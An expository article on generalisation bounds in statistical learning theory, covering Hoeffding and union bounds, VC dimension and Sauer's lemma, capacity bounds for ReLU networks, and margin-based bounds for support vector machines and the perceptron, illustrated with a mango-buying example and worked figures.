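# Generalisation bounds from margins and kernel capacity, and whether they hold for deep networks

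## What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory, the field that studies these bounds, goes back to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. Their bounds depend on capacity, or how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Later bounds depend on the margin or on the properties of a kernel. The margin is the amount by which a model's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, and a kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs.

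*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a puzzle about deep neural networks, which are models built from many layers of adjustable weights. These networks can express so many functions that the classical bounds are uninformative, yet they often predict well even after fitting their training data perfectly. The theorems apply to neural networks as they do to every other learning machine (Skalse, 2023, *VC Theory Overview*), but it is uncertain whether the resulting numbers are small enough to use and whether they explain anything.

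### The setting

In an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, a buyer at the market in Groningen wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, labelled good or bad. A model is any rule that labels every point of the square, such as a straight line with "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. The n mangoes the buyer has already tasted form the sample.

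The theory assumes that each mango, with its label, is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution D that the buyer doesn't know. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A loss function scores each prediction, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model h, R(h), is its expected loss on a new draw from D, which in this case is the probability that it misjudges the next mango. Its empirical risk, R̂(h), is its average loss on a given sample. A trained model's generalisation gap is its risk minus its empirical risk on the training set.

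The buyer can compute R̂(h) but not R(h), because D is unknown. A generalisation bound gives a computable upper limit on R(h), usually R̂(h) plus a term that allows for the gap between the two.

### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a friend gives the buyer a rule before the buyer has tasted anything. Each mango in the sample then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(h), and the question is how far the share of errors in n tosses can stray from that probability. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, answered it for any independent quantities that stay within known limits. For losses between 0 and 1, his inequality gives

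P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing that by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root of 0.00015 is about 0.012. If the friend's rule misjudged 8% of the 10,000 mangoes, its risk is at most about 9.2%, with 95% confidence.

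The δ limits the probability of drawing a sample that makes the rule look so accurate that the ceiling is false. If many buyers each drew their own 10,000 mangoes and did this calculation for the same rule, on average at most one in twenty would get a false ceiling, and none could tell from their sample that theirs was false. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the allowance only from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, but halving the allowance at the same δ takes four times as many mangoes.

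The inequality requires no assumptions about D or the rule, and is somewhat loose as a result. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends computing the binomial distribution of the errors exactly. In his example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 examples. With δ = 0.1 split between the two sides, the exact calculation places the true error between 0.30 and 0.47, while Hoeffding's form gives 0.26 to 0.50. The difference is largest when errors are rare. A rule with no errors on n = 10,000 examples has a risk of at most ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.03% at δ = 0.05, while the square-root formula gives 1.2%.

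### A model chosen with the data in view

Hoeffding's formula does not apply if the buyer chooses the rule after tasting. The buyer could then choose a rule that lists the tasted mangoes with their verdicts and calls every other mango bad. If no two mangoes match exactly in colour and softness, this rule has an empirical risk of zero but is wrong about every good mango not on the list. If half of all mangoes are good, its risk is 50%, while the formula would put it below 1.2%.

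The derivation fails at its first step because h was chosen using the sample, so the errors on that sample are no longer independent events with probability R(h). *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) calls this dependence a primary challenge in analysing the generalisation gap, and much of learning theory consists of ways to handle it.

Picking the best of several candidates is enough to make the formula fail, even without memorising. The lecture notes *Generalization* give the example of someone who takes 100 untrained neural networks and keeps the one that best fits the data. Suppose that all 100 networks guess, so that each has a risk of 50%, and that the sample holds 100 examples. At δ = 0.05 the allowance is 12.2 points, so the formula gives a ceiling below the true risk for any network with 37 errors or fewer. A particular network makes that few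 errors with probability 0.6%. If the networks guess independently, the best of the 100 does so with probability of about 45%.

The repair uses the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of "A or B" is at most the probability of A plus the probability of B. Write down a finite class H of models before seeing the data, and allow each of its |H| members a failure probability of δ/|H|. The failures then add up to at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

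R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Because the inequality holds for all the models at once, it holds for the buyer's model no matter how the buyer chose it. This is the simplest case of uniform convergence, the property that empirical risk is close to risk for all models in a class at once. For the hundred guessing networks, the allowance rises from 12.2 to 19.5 points, and the chance that the luckiest network exceeds it falls below half a percent.

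The allowance grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so it stays small even for large classes. With 10,000 examples and a trillion candidate models, it is 3.9 points. The models' shares of δ need not be equal, but they must be fixed before seeing the data, or the bound may not hold for a model chosen using that data. As *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) explains, weighting each model's failure probability in this way converts any bound for a fixed model into a bound for a chosen one. For example, if the 100 examples on which Langford's classifier made 38 errors had been training data, and the analyst had reserved a tenth of δ for that classifier beforehand, the square-root interval would widen from 0.26–0.50 to 0.22–0.54.

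The bound still gives no useful guarantee for the memorised list, because H would have to include one such list for every sample the buyer might have drawn. Then ln|H| would grow at least in proportion to n, cancelling the n in the denominator. There are infinitely many straight lines across the square, so for them ln|H| is infinite. For infinite classes, the theory replaces the number of models with a measure of capacity, such as VC dimension, the best known.

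### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it exceeds the largest possible error. A network with one million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the allowance is about 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points, although the error cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the allowance to 10 points would take about 1.1 billion examples. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing labels at random. On a balanced two-label problem, random guessing has an expected error of 50%, so a bound of 60% is vacuous by the stricter standard but not by the first.

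A vacuous bound is still true, but it is not evidence that the network will do badly. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that these theorems show that if capacity is small, the gap is small, and this does not imply that a large capacity means a large gap. Skalse adds that the capacity bounds are for the worst case. The network would need as much data as the bound states for some distribution and some labelling it could express, but the labellings that come up in practice may be much easier.

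### What people want from a bound

Someone about to rely on a particular model wants a certificate, which is an upper bound on its risk that is low enough to act on. Only the bound's value matters for this purpose, so a vacuous bound is useless.

Someone choosing between models only needs to know which is better. If the bound on the error rate is 300% for one network and 500% for another, neither bound guarantees anything about the error, but the first network may still be the better choice. Langford mentions this non-quantitative use of bounds, as indirect motivation for the design of learning algorithms, but does not cover it in his tutorial. The proof of a bound does not guarantee that it ranks networks correctly, so this has to be tested by experiment. The finite-class formula does not help to choose within a class, because it adds the same allowance to every member and so ranks them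 exactly as their empirical risks do.

A bound must do more to explain why a training method works. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, argue that a bound must at least be nonvacuous to explain generalisation. That seems right for explaining a particular error rate, though a bound with a poor constant might still show correctly how the gap changes with the amount of data. Even a small bound is not sufficient. Gastpar and colleagues observe that testing a model on fresh data bounds its risk well but gives little insight into why the method succeeded. They want a bound to provide what they call a scientific theory, one that predicts how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions and can inform the design of new algorithms.

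### Held-out data or training data

A held-out bound is computed from examples that played no part in training or choosing the model. The trained network is a fixed rule with respect to these examples, so Hoeffding's fixed-model bound applies, as does Langford's exact version. Capacity doesn't enter the calculation, even if the network has a trillion weights and has memorised its entire training set. Langford describes the exact version as essentially perfectly tight.

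*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes a training-set bound as one that uses the same sample to train the model and to evaluate the bound. Such a bound has to account for every model that training could have produced, which is why it depends on capacity.

One drawback of held-out bounds is that the test examples can't be used for training. Langford notes that for some natural combinations of problem and algorithm, moving them into the training set would cut the true error from 0.5 to 0. He also compared a held-out bound, with a fifth of the data reserved for testing, against a training-set bound, with all the data used for training, on a collection of standard small datasets. The training-set bound, a refined form of the union bound above, was never vacuous and was sometimes the better of the two on the smaller datasets. This result is encouraging for simple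 classifiers, but it does not carry over to a network with millions of weights, where the number of settings alone reaches the figures given above.

The held-out set also requires discipline. If the analyst consults it to choose between models, the union bound applies to it as well. Kawaguchi and colleagues work through such a case with 10,000 validation examples. The set of candidates may depend on the training data in any way, but if the search consulted the validation set, the candidates must include every model the search could have reached, even those it never visited. The paper reports a worst-case allowance of 6.94 points for a trillion candidates at δ = 0.1, but its formula gives that figure for a billion and about 7.9 points for a trillion. The Hoeffding version above gives 3.9 points for a trillion, so the guarantee is usable whichever figure is taken.

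Repeated use of held-out data is harder to account for, since each answer can influence the next question. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the held-out data. If a model's average scores on the training and held-out sets differ by no more than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

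### New draws from the same source

Langford's tutorial calls independent draws from D the "only unverifiable assumption" and says the strength of all its results depends on it. His example is weather prediction, where the assumption holds roughly for well-separated days and poorly for consecutive ones. In the mango example, if the 10,000 mangoes came from ten crates and all the fruit in a crate were alike, the buyer would effectively have ten independent draws, and the allowance at δ = 0.05 would be 39 percentage points instead of 1.2.

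The other half of the assumption is that the next mango comes from the same D. Skalse points out that these theorems define error relative to the distribution that supplied the training data, so they assume that the distribution doesn't change between training and use. In every bound above, generalising "beyond the training data" means doing well on new draws from the same source. The guarantee no longer holds if the buyer moves to a different market, or if a stallholder learns the rule and starts dyeing the fruit. Bounds for such cases exist, but they need further assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

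## VC dimension and the capacity of a class of models, 1971–1995

Most of the infinitely many straight lines across the mango buyer's square label the sample in the same way as other lines. If the buyer tilts a line slightly without passing over any tasted mango, every tasted mango keeps its label and the empirical risk stays the same. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore counted the ways the models can label a finite set of points instead of counting the models. They had announced the result in a three-page note in 1968, and Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the note's introduction already gives the construction of learning algorithms as a purpose.

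### Shattering and the growth function

The growth function Π(n) of a class is the largest number of different labellings that its models can give to a set of n points. With two labels, it can't exceed 2ⁿ. A class shatters a set of points if its models can produce every labelling of that set. The VC dimension of the class, h, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

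Suppose the buyer measures only softness and calls a mango good if it is softer than some threshold. The threshold can fall in n + 1 places among n mangoes of different softness, so Π(n) = n + 1. The class shatters any single mango but no pair, because no threshold makes the harder mango good and the softer one bad, so its VC dimension is 1.

Straight lines in the square have a VC dimension of 3. Three mangoes that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all eight. A line with all three mangoes on one side makes them all good or all bad, depending on which side counts as good. A line can also separate any one mango from the other two, and three choices of mango with two choices of side give the remaining six labellings. Three mangoes in a row would not work, since no line separates the middle one from both its neighbours, but Burges (1998) notes in *A Tutorial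 on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that the definition requires only that some set of three can be shattered.

Any set of four mangoes can be labelled good and bad in a way that no line can separate. If one mango lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate the labels when that mango is bad and the corners are good, because any side of a line that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise the four mangoes are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line can separate the labels when one pair of opposite corners is good and the other pair is bad. The diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line.

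Beyond three points, lines fall behind quickly. On n points with no three in a row they produce n² − n + 2 labellings, which is 14 of the 16 for four points and 92 of the 1,024 for ten. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that every class behaves in one of two ways. Either its growth function equals 2ⁿ for every n, or it never exceeds n^(h+1) + 1. Norbert Sauer found the best possible limit in 1972, now known as Sauer's lemma:

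Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,h),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. For n above h + 1, the sum is at most (en/h)^h. Others found the lemma too. Sauer told Bottou he had heard that Perles proved it at Shelah's request, that both men forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the lemma through a stronger claim, that a class gives a set of points at most as many labellings as the set has shattered subsets, counting the empty one. They use induction on the number of points. If one point is removed, the rest have at most as many labellings as shattered subsets. Some of these labellings extend to the removed point with either label, so each of them adds one extra labelling to the full count. By induction again, there are at most as many of these extra labellings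 as there are subsets of the rest shattered by the models that produce them. The class also shatters each of those subsets with the removed point added, so the extra labellings number at most the shattered subsets that contain the removed point. Since no shattered subset has more than h members, the total is at most the number of subsets of size h or less. For lines and four points that limit is 15, and the true count is 14.

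### The proof of the VC bound

A model's risk depends on every mango that could be drawn from D, while the growth function only counts labellings of finite sets. To connect the two, the proof adds an imaginary second sample of n mangoes, usually called the ghost sample. Suppose some model has a gap of more than ε between its empirical risk and its risk. If n is at least 2/ε², that model's error rate on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least one half. When it is, the model's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some model has such a gap is therefore at most twice the probability that some model's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

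The next step is symmetrisation. All 2n mangoes come from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which sample each one is in. We pair each real mango with a ghost and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. With the 2n mangoes held fixed, only the coins are random. For one model, the difference between the two error rates is then an average of n independent terms with random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it exceeds ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). Vapnik and Chervonenkis got the same bound by averaging over all orderings of the 2n points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the coin version.

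Finally, models that label all 2n mangoes identically have identical error rates on both samples, so the union bound needs one term per labelling instead of one per model. There are at most Π(2n) labellings, which gives

P( some f in the class has |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

If h is finite, Π(2n) grows only as a power of n, and the exponential shrinks much faster than Π(2n) grows, so the right-hand side goes to zero whatever D is.

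Burges quotes a sharper version from Vapnik's 1995 book. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ( h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

The term h(ln(2n/h) + 1) is the logarithm of Sauer's limit for 2n points. Solving the 1971 inequality for ε gives the same expression with an extra factor of 8 under the root.

Suppose the buyer records ten measurements of each mango and separates good from bad with a flat boundary, the ten-dimensional counterpart of a line. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so h = 11. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2n/h) is about 7.5. The allowance is then √((11 × (7.5 + 1) + ln 80) / 10,000) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 percentage points. The 1971 constants would give 28 points. For lines in the original square, the allowance is 5.8 points, compared with 1.2 for a rule fixed in advance.

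These allowances can be far larger than the real gap. Burges tried to violate the bound with a "notebook classifier", which is the memorised list limited to the first m training examples and has VC dimension m. If half of all mangoes are good and the notebook holds 1,000 of the 10,000 examples, its training error is about 45% and its risk about 50%. The gap is then about 5 percentage points, while the allowance is 63.

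### Finite dimension as the condition for learning

A class is learnable in the distribution-free sense if some learning algorithm comes within any chosen ε of the class's lowest risk, with any chosen confidence 1 − δ, from a number of examples that doesn't depend on D. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class of binary classifiers is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension h is finite, and that uniform convergence holds under the same condition. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth with making the connection to learnability in 1989. The theorem also states that the number of examples required is (h + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to constant factors, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on h.

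The VC bound shows that a finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the class shatters a set of 2n points, and let D be uniform over them. A sample of n examples covers at most half of the set, and its labels give no information about the remaining labels, because the class contains a model for every way of completing them. For any learning algorithm, there is therefore a labelling for which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some model in the class makes no errors. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters a set of 2n points for every n, so no sample size is large enough to guarantee a low risk with high probability.

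The labelling in this argument is chosen to defeat the algorithm, so a high VC dimension removes the guarantee but does not mean the algorithm will fail. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new mango the label of the most similar one already tasted. The rule can fit any labels, so its VC dimension is infinite, yet it often predicts well.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had also proved a finer condition for a single known distribution. It uses the logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample of n points, averaged over samples and divided by n. Uniform convergence holds for that distribution exactly when this quantity tends to zero as n grows. If the market only ever sold 1,000 distinct mangoes, no class could produce more than 2^1000 labellings, so uniform convergence would hold even for the class of all possible rules. To use this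 condition, the buyer would have to know D, which he doesn't. Bounds based on VC dimension avoid that requirement because they hold even for the worst D.

### Structural risk minimisation

A class with a small VC dimension h has a small allowance, but it may contain no good rule. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation balances the allowance against the empirical risk. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a nested sequence of classes with growing VC dimension and divides δ among them. The algorithm then picks the model with the lowest sum of empirical risk and allowance, using the allowance of the smallest class that contains the model. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the allowance as a penalty on complexity.

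For the mangoes, the classes could be straight lines, curves of degree two and curves of degree three, with VC dimensions of 3, 6 and 10. Suppose n = 10,000, each class gets a third of δ = 0.05, and the best model in each has the training error shown.

| Boundary | VC dimension | Training error | Allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 14.0% | 5.9 points | 19.9% |
| Degree two | 6 | 9.0% | 7.8 points | 16.8% |
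| Degree three | 10 | 8.5% | 9.6 points | 18.1% |

The cubic has the lowest training error, but structural risk minimisation selects the quadratic. Covering three classes instead of one raises the allowance for lines only from 5.8 to 5.9 points. The sum of training error and allowance is a valid upper limit on each model's risk, but the model with the lowest limit need not have the lowest risk.

The buyer must fix the sequence before seeing the data. Otherwise they could find the cubic that fits best, declare a class containing only that curve, and claim a VC dimension of zero for a model picked from an infinite set. Measures of capacity that depend on the sample, such as the margin, therefore need an extra argument.

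### Why counting parameters isn't enough

VC dimension does not always equal the number of adjustable parameters, as it does in the examples so far. Burges presents a counterexample due to Levin and Denker, a class with infinite VC dimension and only one parameter, α. Each model labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). The class can shatter any number of points placed at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any choice of labels, a suitable α is π plus, for each point labelled negative, π times the reciprocal of that point.

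For the labels plus, minus, plus on the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, α is π + 100π = 101π. At 0.1 the angle is 10.1π, which is five full turns plus 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At 0.01 the angle is 1.01π and the sine is negative. At 0.001 it is 0.101π and the sine is positive. The decimal digits of α/π store the labels, with one digit determining the sign at each point. However, the class can't shatter every set of points. No α gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4.

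The trick depends on unlimited precision. If α is a 32-bit number, the class has at most 2³² models, and since shattering k points requires at least 2ᵏ models, its VC dimension is at most 32. A class can also have far more parameters than its VC dimension. If a network has a million weights but its layers only add and multiply by constants, its boundary in the mango square is still a straight line, so the class of such networks has a VC dimension of 3.

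### Neural networks

Most modern networks pass the output of each internal unit through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. This function consists of two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. In 1989 Baum and Haussler showed that the VC dimension of a network of on-off units is at most of order W log U, where W is the number of weights and U the number of units. In 1995 Goldberg and Jerrum proved an upper bound of order W² for networks of piecewise-polynomial units, which include ReLUs.

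Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, nearly closed the question for ReLU networks. Among all piecewise-linear networks with W weights and L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between

c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W,

where c and C are constants. Depth therefore multiplies the capacity of these networks, whereas for on-off units it makes no difference to the order of growth.

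The lower limit comes from a specially built network that stores labels in the digits of its weights, much as the sine family does. The first layer selects one weight, and the later layers extract one of its binary digits. The paper's explicit counts allow a network with exactly a million weights and 13 layers, in which 909,750 weights store 22 labels each, so it shatters about 20 million points. This network has more than 900,000 inputs, which makes it very different from an image classifier, so the figure shows what a million weights can do in the worst case and doesn't measure any network in use.

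A certificate requires an upper bound on h for the specific network. A fully connected ReLU network that classifies 18-by-18-pixel images into two classes, with nine hidden layers of 333 units each, has about a million weights. The explicit upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues limits its VC dimension to about 128 million. If the weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, the argument used for the sine family lowers this limit to 32 million.

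With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, Vapnik's allowance exceeds 100 percentage points once h passes about 18,700, and it falls to 10 points only when h is 58 or less. When h is 32 million, the formula no longer applies as written, because Sauer's power limit assumes more points than dimensions. That limit is replaced by the largest possible number of labellings of 100,000 points, whose logarithm is 100,000 × ln 2, or about 69,300. Dividing by 50,000 and taking the square root gives 1.18, an allowance of 118 points. This is still vacuous, though far below the 1,490 points that came from counting every setting of a million weights.

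The same is true of larger networks. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives a VC dimension above a billion for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers and about 25 million weights. This figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because the lower limit was proved for specially built networks. But loose upper limits don't fully explain the difficulty, since real networks can fit their training images even when the labels are random.

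VC guarantees for large networks require more data than the networks seem to need in practice. Skalse gives a worst-case lower limit of (h − 1)/(32ε) examples for learning a class of VC dimension h to error ε, even when the class contains a perfect model. For the 13-layer network that shatters 20 million points, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take more than six million examples. VC dimension is also a poor guide for choosing between networks. As UBC notes, widening the hidden layers often improves generalisation but worsens every bound that grows with the number of weights.

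## Margins in place of dimension, 1992–2002

If the buyer records a million features for each of 10,000 mangoes, the VC bound for flat boundaries is vacuous. Support vector machines are linear classifiers that often work in spaces this large and, with some kernels, in infinitely many dimensions. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, point out that these classifiers often generalise well even then. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the training method in 1992. Of the boundaries that separate the training examples, it picks the one whose nearest example is farthest away. Over the next ten years, theorists worked out how this distance can replace the dimension in a generalisation bound.

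### The maximum-margin boundary

The label y is +1 for a good mango and −1 for a bad one. A linear classifier with weight vector w and offset b gives each point x the score w·x + b and predicts the sign of the score, so the boundary is where the score is zero. The margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. (This matches the earlier definition if the labels +1 and −1 have scores (w·x + b)/2 and −(w·x + b)/2.) When w has length 1, the margin is also the signed distance from the example to the boundary.

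Suppose the buyer has tasted a bad mango at (0.2, 0.1) and a good one at (0.8, 0.9), which are 1 apart. Many lines separate them. The maximum-margin line crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle, 0.5 from each mango. Further mangoes don't move the line if they are on the correct side and at least 0.5 from it.

To find this boundary in general, the algorithm minimises ‖w‖², the squared length of w, subject to

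yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The constraint sets the smallest score to 1, which puts the nearest example at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. The problem is convex, so training always finds the global minimum. The support vectors are the examples that determine the boundary, and removing any other example does not change it.

If good and bad mangoes overlap, no w satisfies all the constraints. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik added the soft margin in 1995, which minimises

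‖w‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the required score, and λ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. A low λ gives a wide margin with many examples inside it.

An early guarantee for support vector machines uses the number of support vectors. If we remove a training example that isn't a support vector and retrain, the boundary doesn't change and still classifies that example correctly. Repeating this test for every example therefore produces at most as many errors as there are support vectors. Averaging over samples shows that the expected risk after training on n − 1 examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n. The dimension doesn't appear in this result, but Burges had yet to find a use for the bound, because the error often rises while the number of support vectors falls.

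### The radius–margin bound and its gap

Vapnik's better-known argument is about capacity. Let the data lie in a ball of radius R. (R on its own is the radius, and R(f) is still the risk of f.) Vapnik claimed that flat boundaries with a margin of at least γ have a VC dimension of at most

min(⌈R²/γ²⌉, d) + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

A short argument shows where R²/γ² comes from. Take boundaries through the centre of the ball, so that b = 0, and suppose they can shatter r points with margin γ. Then for every labelling there is a w of length 1 with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at all r points. Adding up these inequalities gives

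rγ ≤ w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

If we choose the labels by tossing coins, the average squared length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, because the cross terms average to zero. That sum is at most rR², so for at least one labelling the length is at most R√r. For that labelling rγ ≤ R√r, so r ≤ R²/γ².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 points, even in a million dimensions. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Vapnik's allowance with a VC dimension of 101 is about 25 percentage points. The bound based on the million dimensions alone was vacuous.

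But this last step isn't valid, because the VC bound needs a class fixed before the data are seen. A line has a margin only relative to a particular set of points, so the buyer must taste the sample before learning that a line has a margin of 0.1 on it. Before tasting, the buyer could have named only the class of all flat boundaries.

Burges called the original argument "known to be flawed" for this reason. He also thought it failed to cover new examples that fall within γ of the boundary, where no training example lies. He built a class of "gap tolerant classifiers" that avoids both problems. Each consists of a ball and two parallel planes, and any point outside the ball or between the planes counts as correctly classified. If the maximum size of the ball and the minimum width of the gap are set in advance, the class obeys Vapnik's formula. Burges didn't regard this as a proof for support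 vector machines, because they can mislabel points in the gap.

Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, traced the gap through Vapnik's 1998 book. In one theorem, Vapnik measures the margin on the training data together with a "working sample", the unlabelled points that the machine will later classify. He cites this theorem in a later one but leaves out the working sample. To apply the first theorem, the buyer would have to supply every future mango at training time. The margin over all the mangoes could be much narrower than the margin over the tasted ones, and the boundary with the widest margin might no longer be unique.

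Vapnik also proved a bound on expected risk that doesn't have this gap. For maximum-margin boundaries through the origin, the expected risk after training on n − 1 examples is at most the expected value of R²/γ², divided by n. This supports using wide margins, but the bound is an average over samples and gives no high-probability guarantee for any particular training sample.

Burges also tested whether the flawed bound could help choose between models. He trained support vector machines on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, varied the width of the kernel, and measured the error on 60,000 others. The bound was about 100 times too high, but in the case he plotted, it was lowest at the same width as the test error. For digits 2 to 9, the width with the lowest bound was within a factor of two of the best one. The support-vector count gave a tighter bound, but that bound had no minimum over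 the widths he tried, so it couldn't help him choose one.

### Fat-shattering

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, repaired the argument with the fat-shattering dimension, a scale-dependent measure of capacity for classes of real-valued functions. A class γ-shatters a set of points if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above its level at each point labelled plus and at least γ below its level at each point labelled minus. The dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

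The definition of fat(γ) doesn't depend on the sample, so one can bound fat(γ) for every γ before seeing any data. The data then determine only which γ applies, much as structural risk minimisation picks one class from a sequence fixed in advance. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B on a ball of radius R, fat(γ) is at most (BR/γ)². The coin-tossing argument also proves this bound when applied to the difference between the functions that realise a labelling and its opposite.

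The theorem covers a classifier that gets all n training examples right with a margin of at least γ. As Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, restate it, with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most

(2/n) · ( k log₂(8en/k) log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ) ), where k = fat(γ/8).

Like the VC proof, the proof uses a ghost sample. It counts functions that differ by more than a small tolerance at some of the 2n points, whereas the VC proof counts labellings of those points. The margin makes this tolerance harmless, because a slight change in score can't alter the label of an example well clear of the boundary. The fat-shattering dimension limits the number of such functions, as Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings.

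With this repair, the bound is loose. For B = R = 1 and γ = 0.1, k can be as large as 6,400, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 11,900%. It falls below 100% only at around five million examples. A few years later, *PAC-Bayes & Margins* removed a factor of (log n)² and reduced the constants to 9 or 18.

Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini extended the theorem to soft margins by adding coordinates to the space. Let D be the square root of the summed squares of the amounts by which training examples fall short of margin γ. Each training example gets an extra coordinate of its own, with value Δ, and the weights on these coordinates make up every shortfall. In the enlarged space the classifier has a margin of γ on the whole sample, and the extra weights have no effect on new points. However, the squared radius grows from R² to R² + Δ², and the squared length of w from 1 to 1 + D²/Δ². The product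 of the two is smallest at Δ² = RD, where it equals (R + D)².

The soft-margin bound therefore has (R + D)²/γ² in place of R²/γ², up to constants. If 100 mangoes each fall short of the margin by 0.05, then D = 0.5, and for R = 1 and γ = 0.1 the ratio rises from 100 to 225. Minimising the number of training errors is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. But D is easy to minimise, and one early version of the soft-margin machine in effect does so.

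### A better guarantee for a simpler algorithm

The ratio R²/γ² had appeared thirty years earlier in the analysis of the perceptron, a learning algorithm for linear classifiers. The perceptron starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples, adding yx to w whenever it misclassifies x. Novikoff proved in the early 1960s that if some boundary through the origin separates the data with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes. If w* is the unit normal to that boundary, pointing toward the positive examples, each mistake raises w·w* by at least γ and ‖w‖² by at most R². After m mistakes, mγ ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√m, so m ≤ R²/γ².

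The final w depends only on the examples that the perceptron got wrong at some point. If k examples determine the classifier and it is right about the other n − k, those others act as a test set, and a union bound over the possible choices of k examples covers the fact that the data picked them. Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity*, used this to bound the risk by

( ln C(n,k) + ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k).

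They applied the formula to ten tasks, each requiring the recognition of one digit, with 60,000 training images. For the digit 0, the bound was 6.7% for the perceptron and 11.2% for the support vector machine, while both classifiers had a measured error of 0.2%. The fat-shattering bound would have required more than 410 million images to fall to 11.2%.

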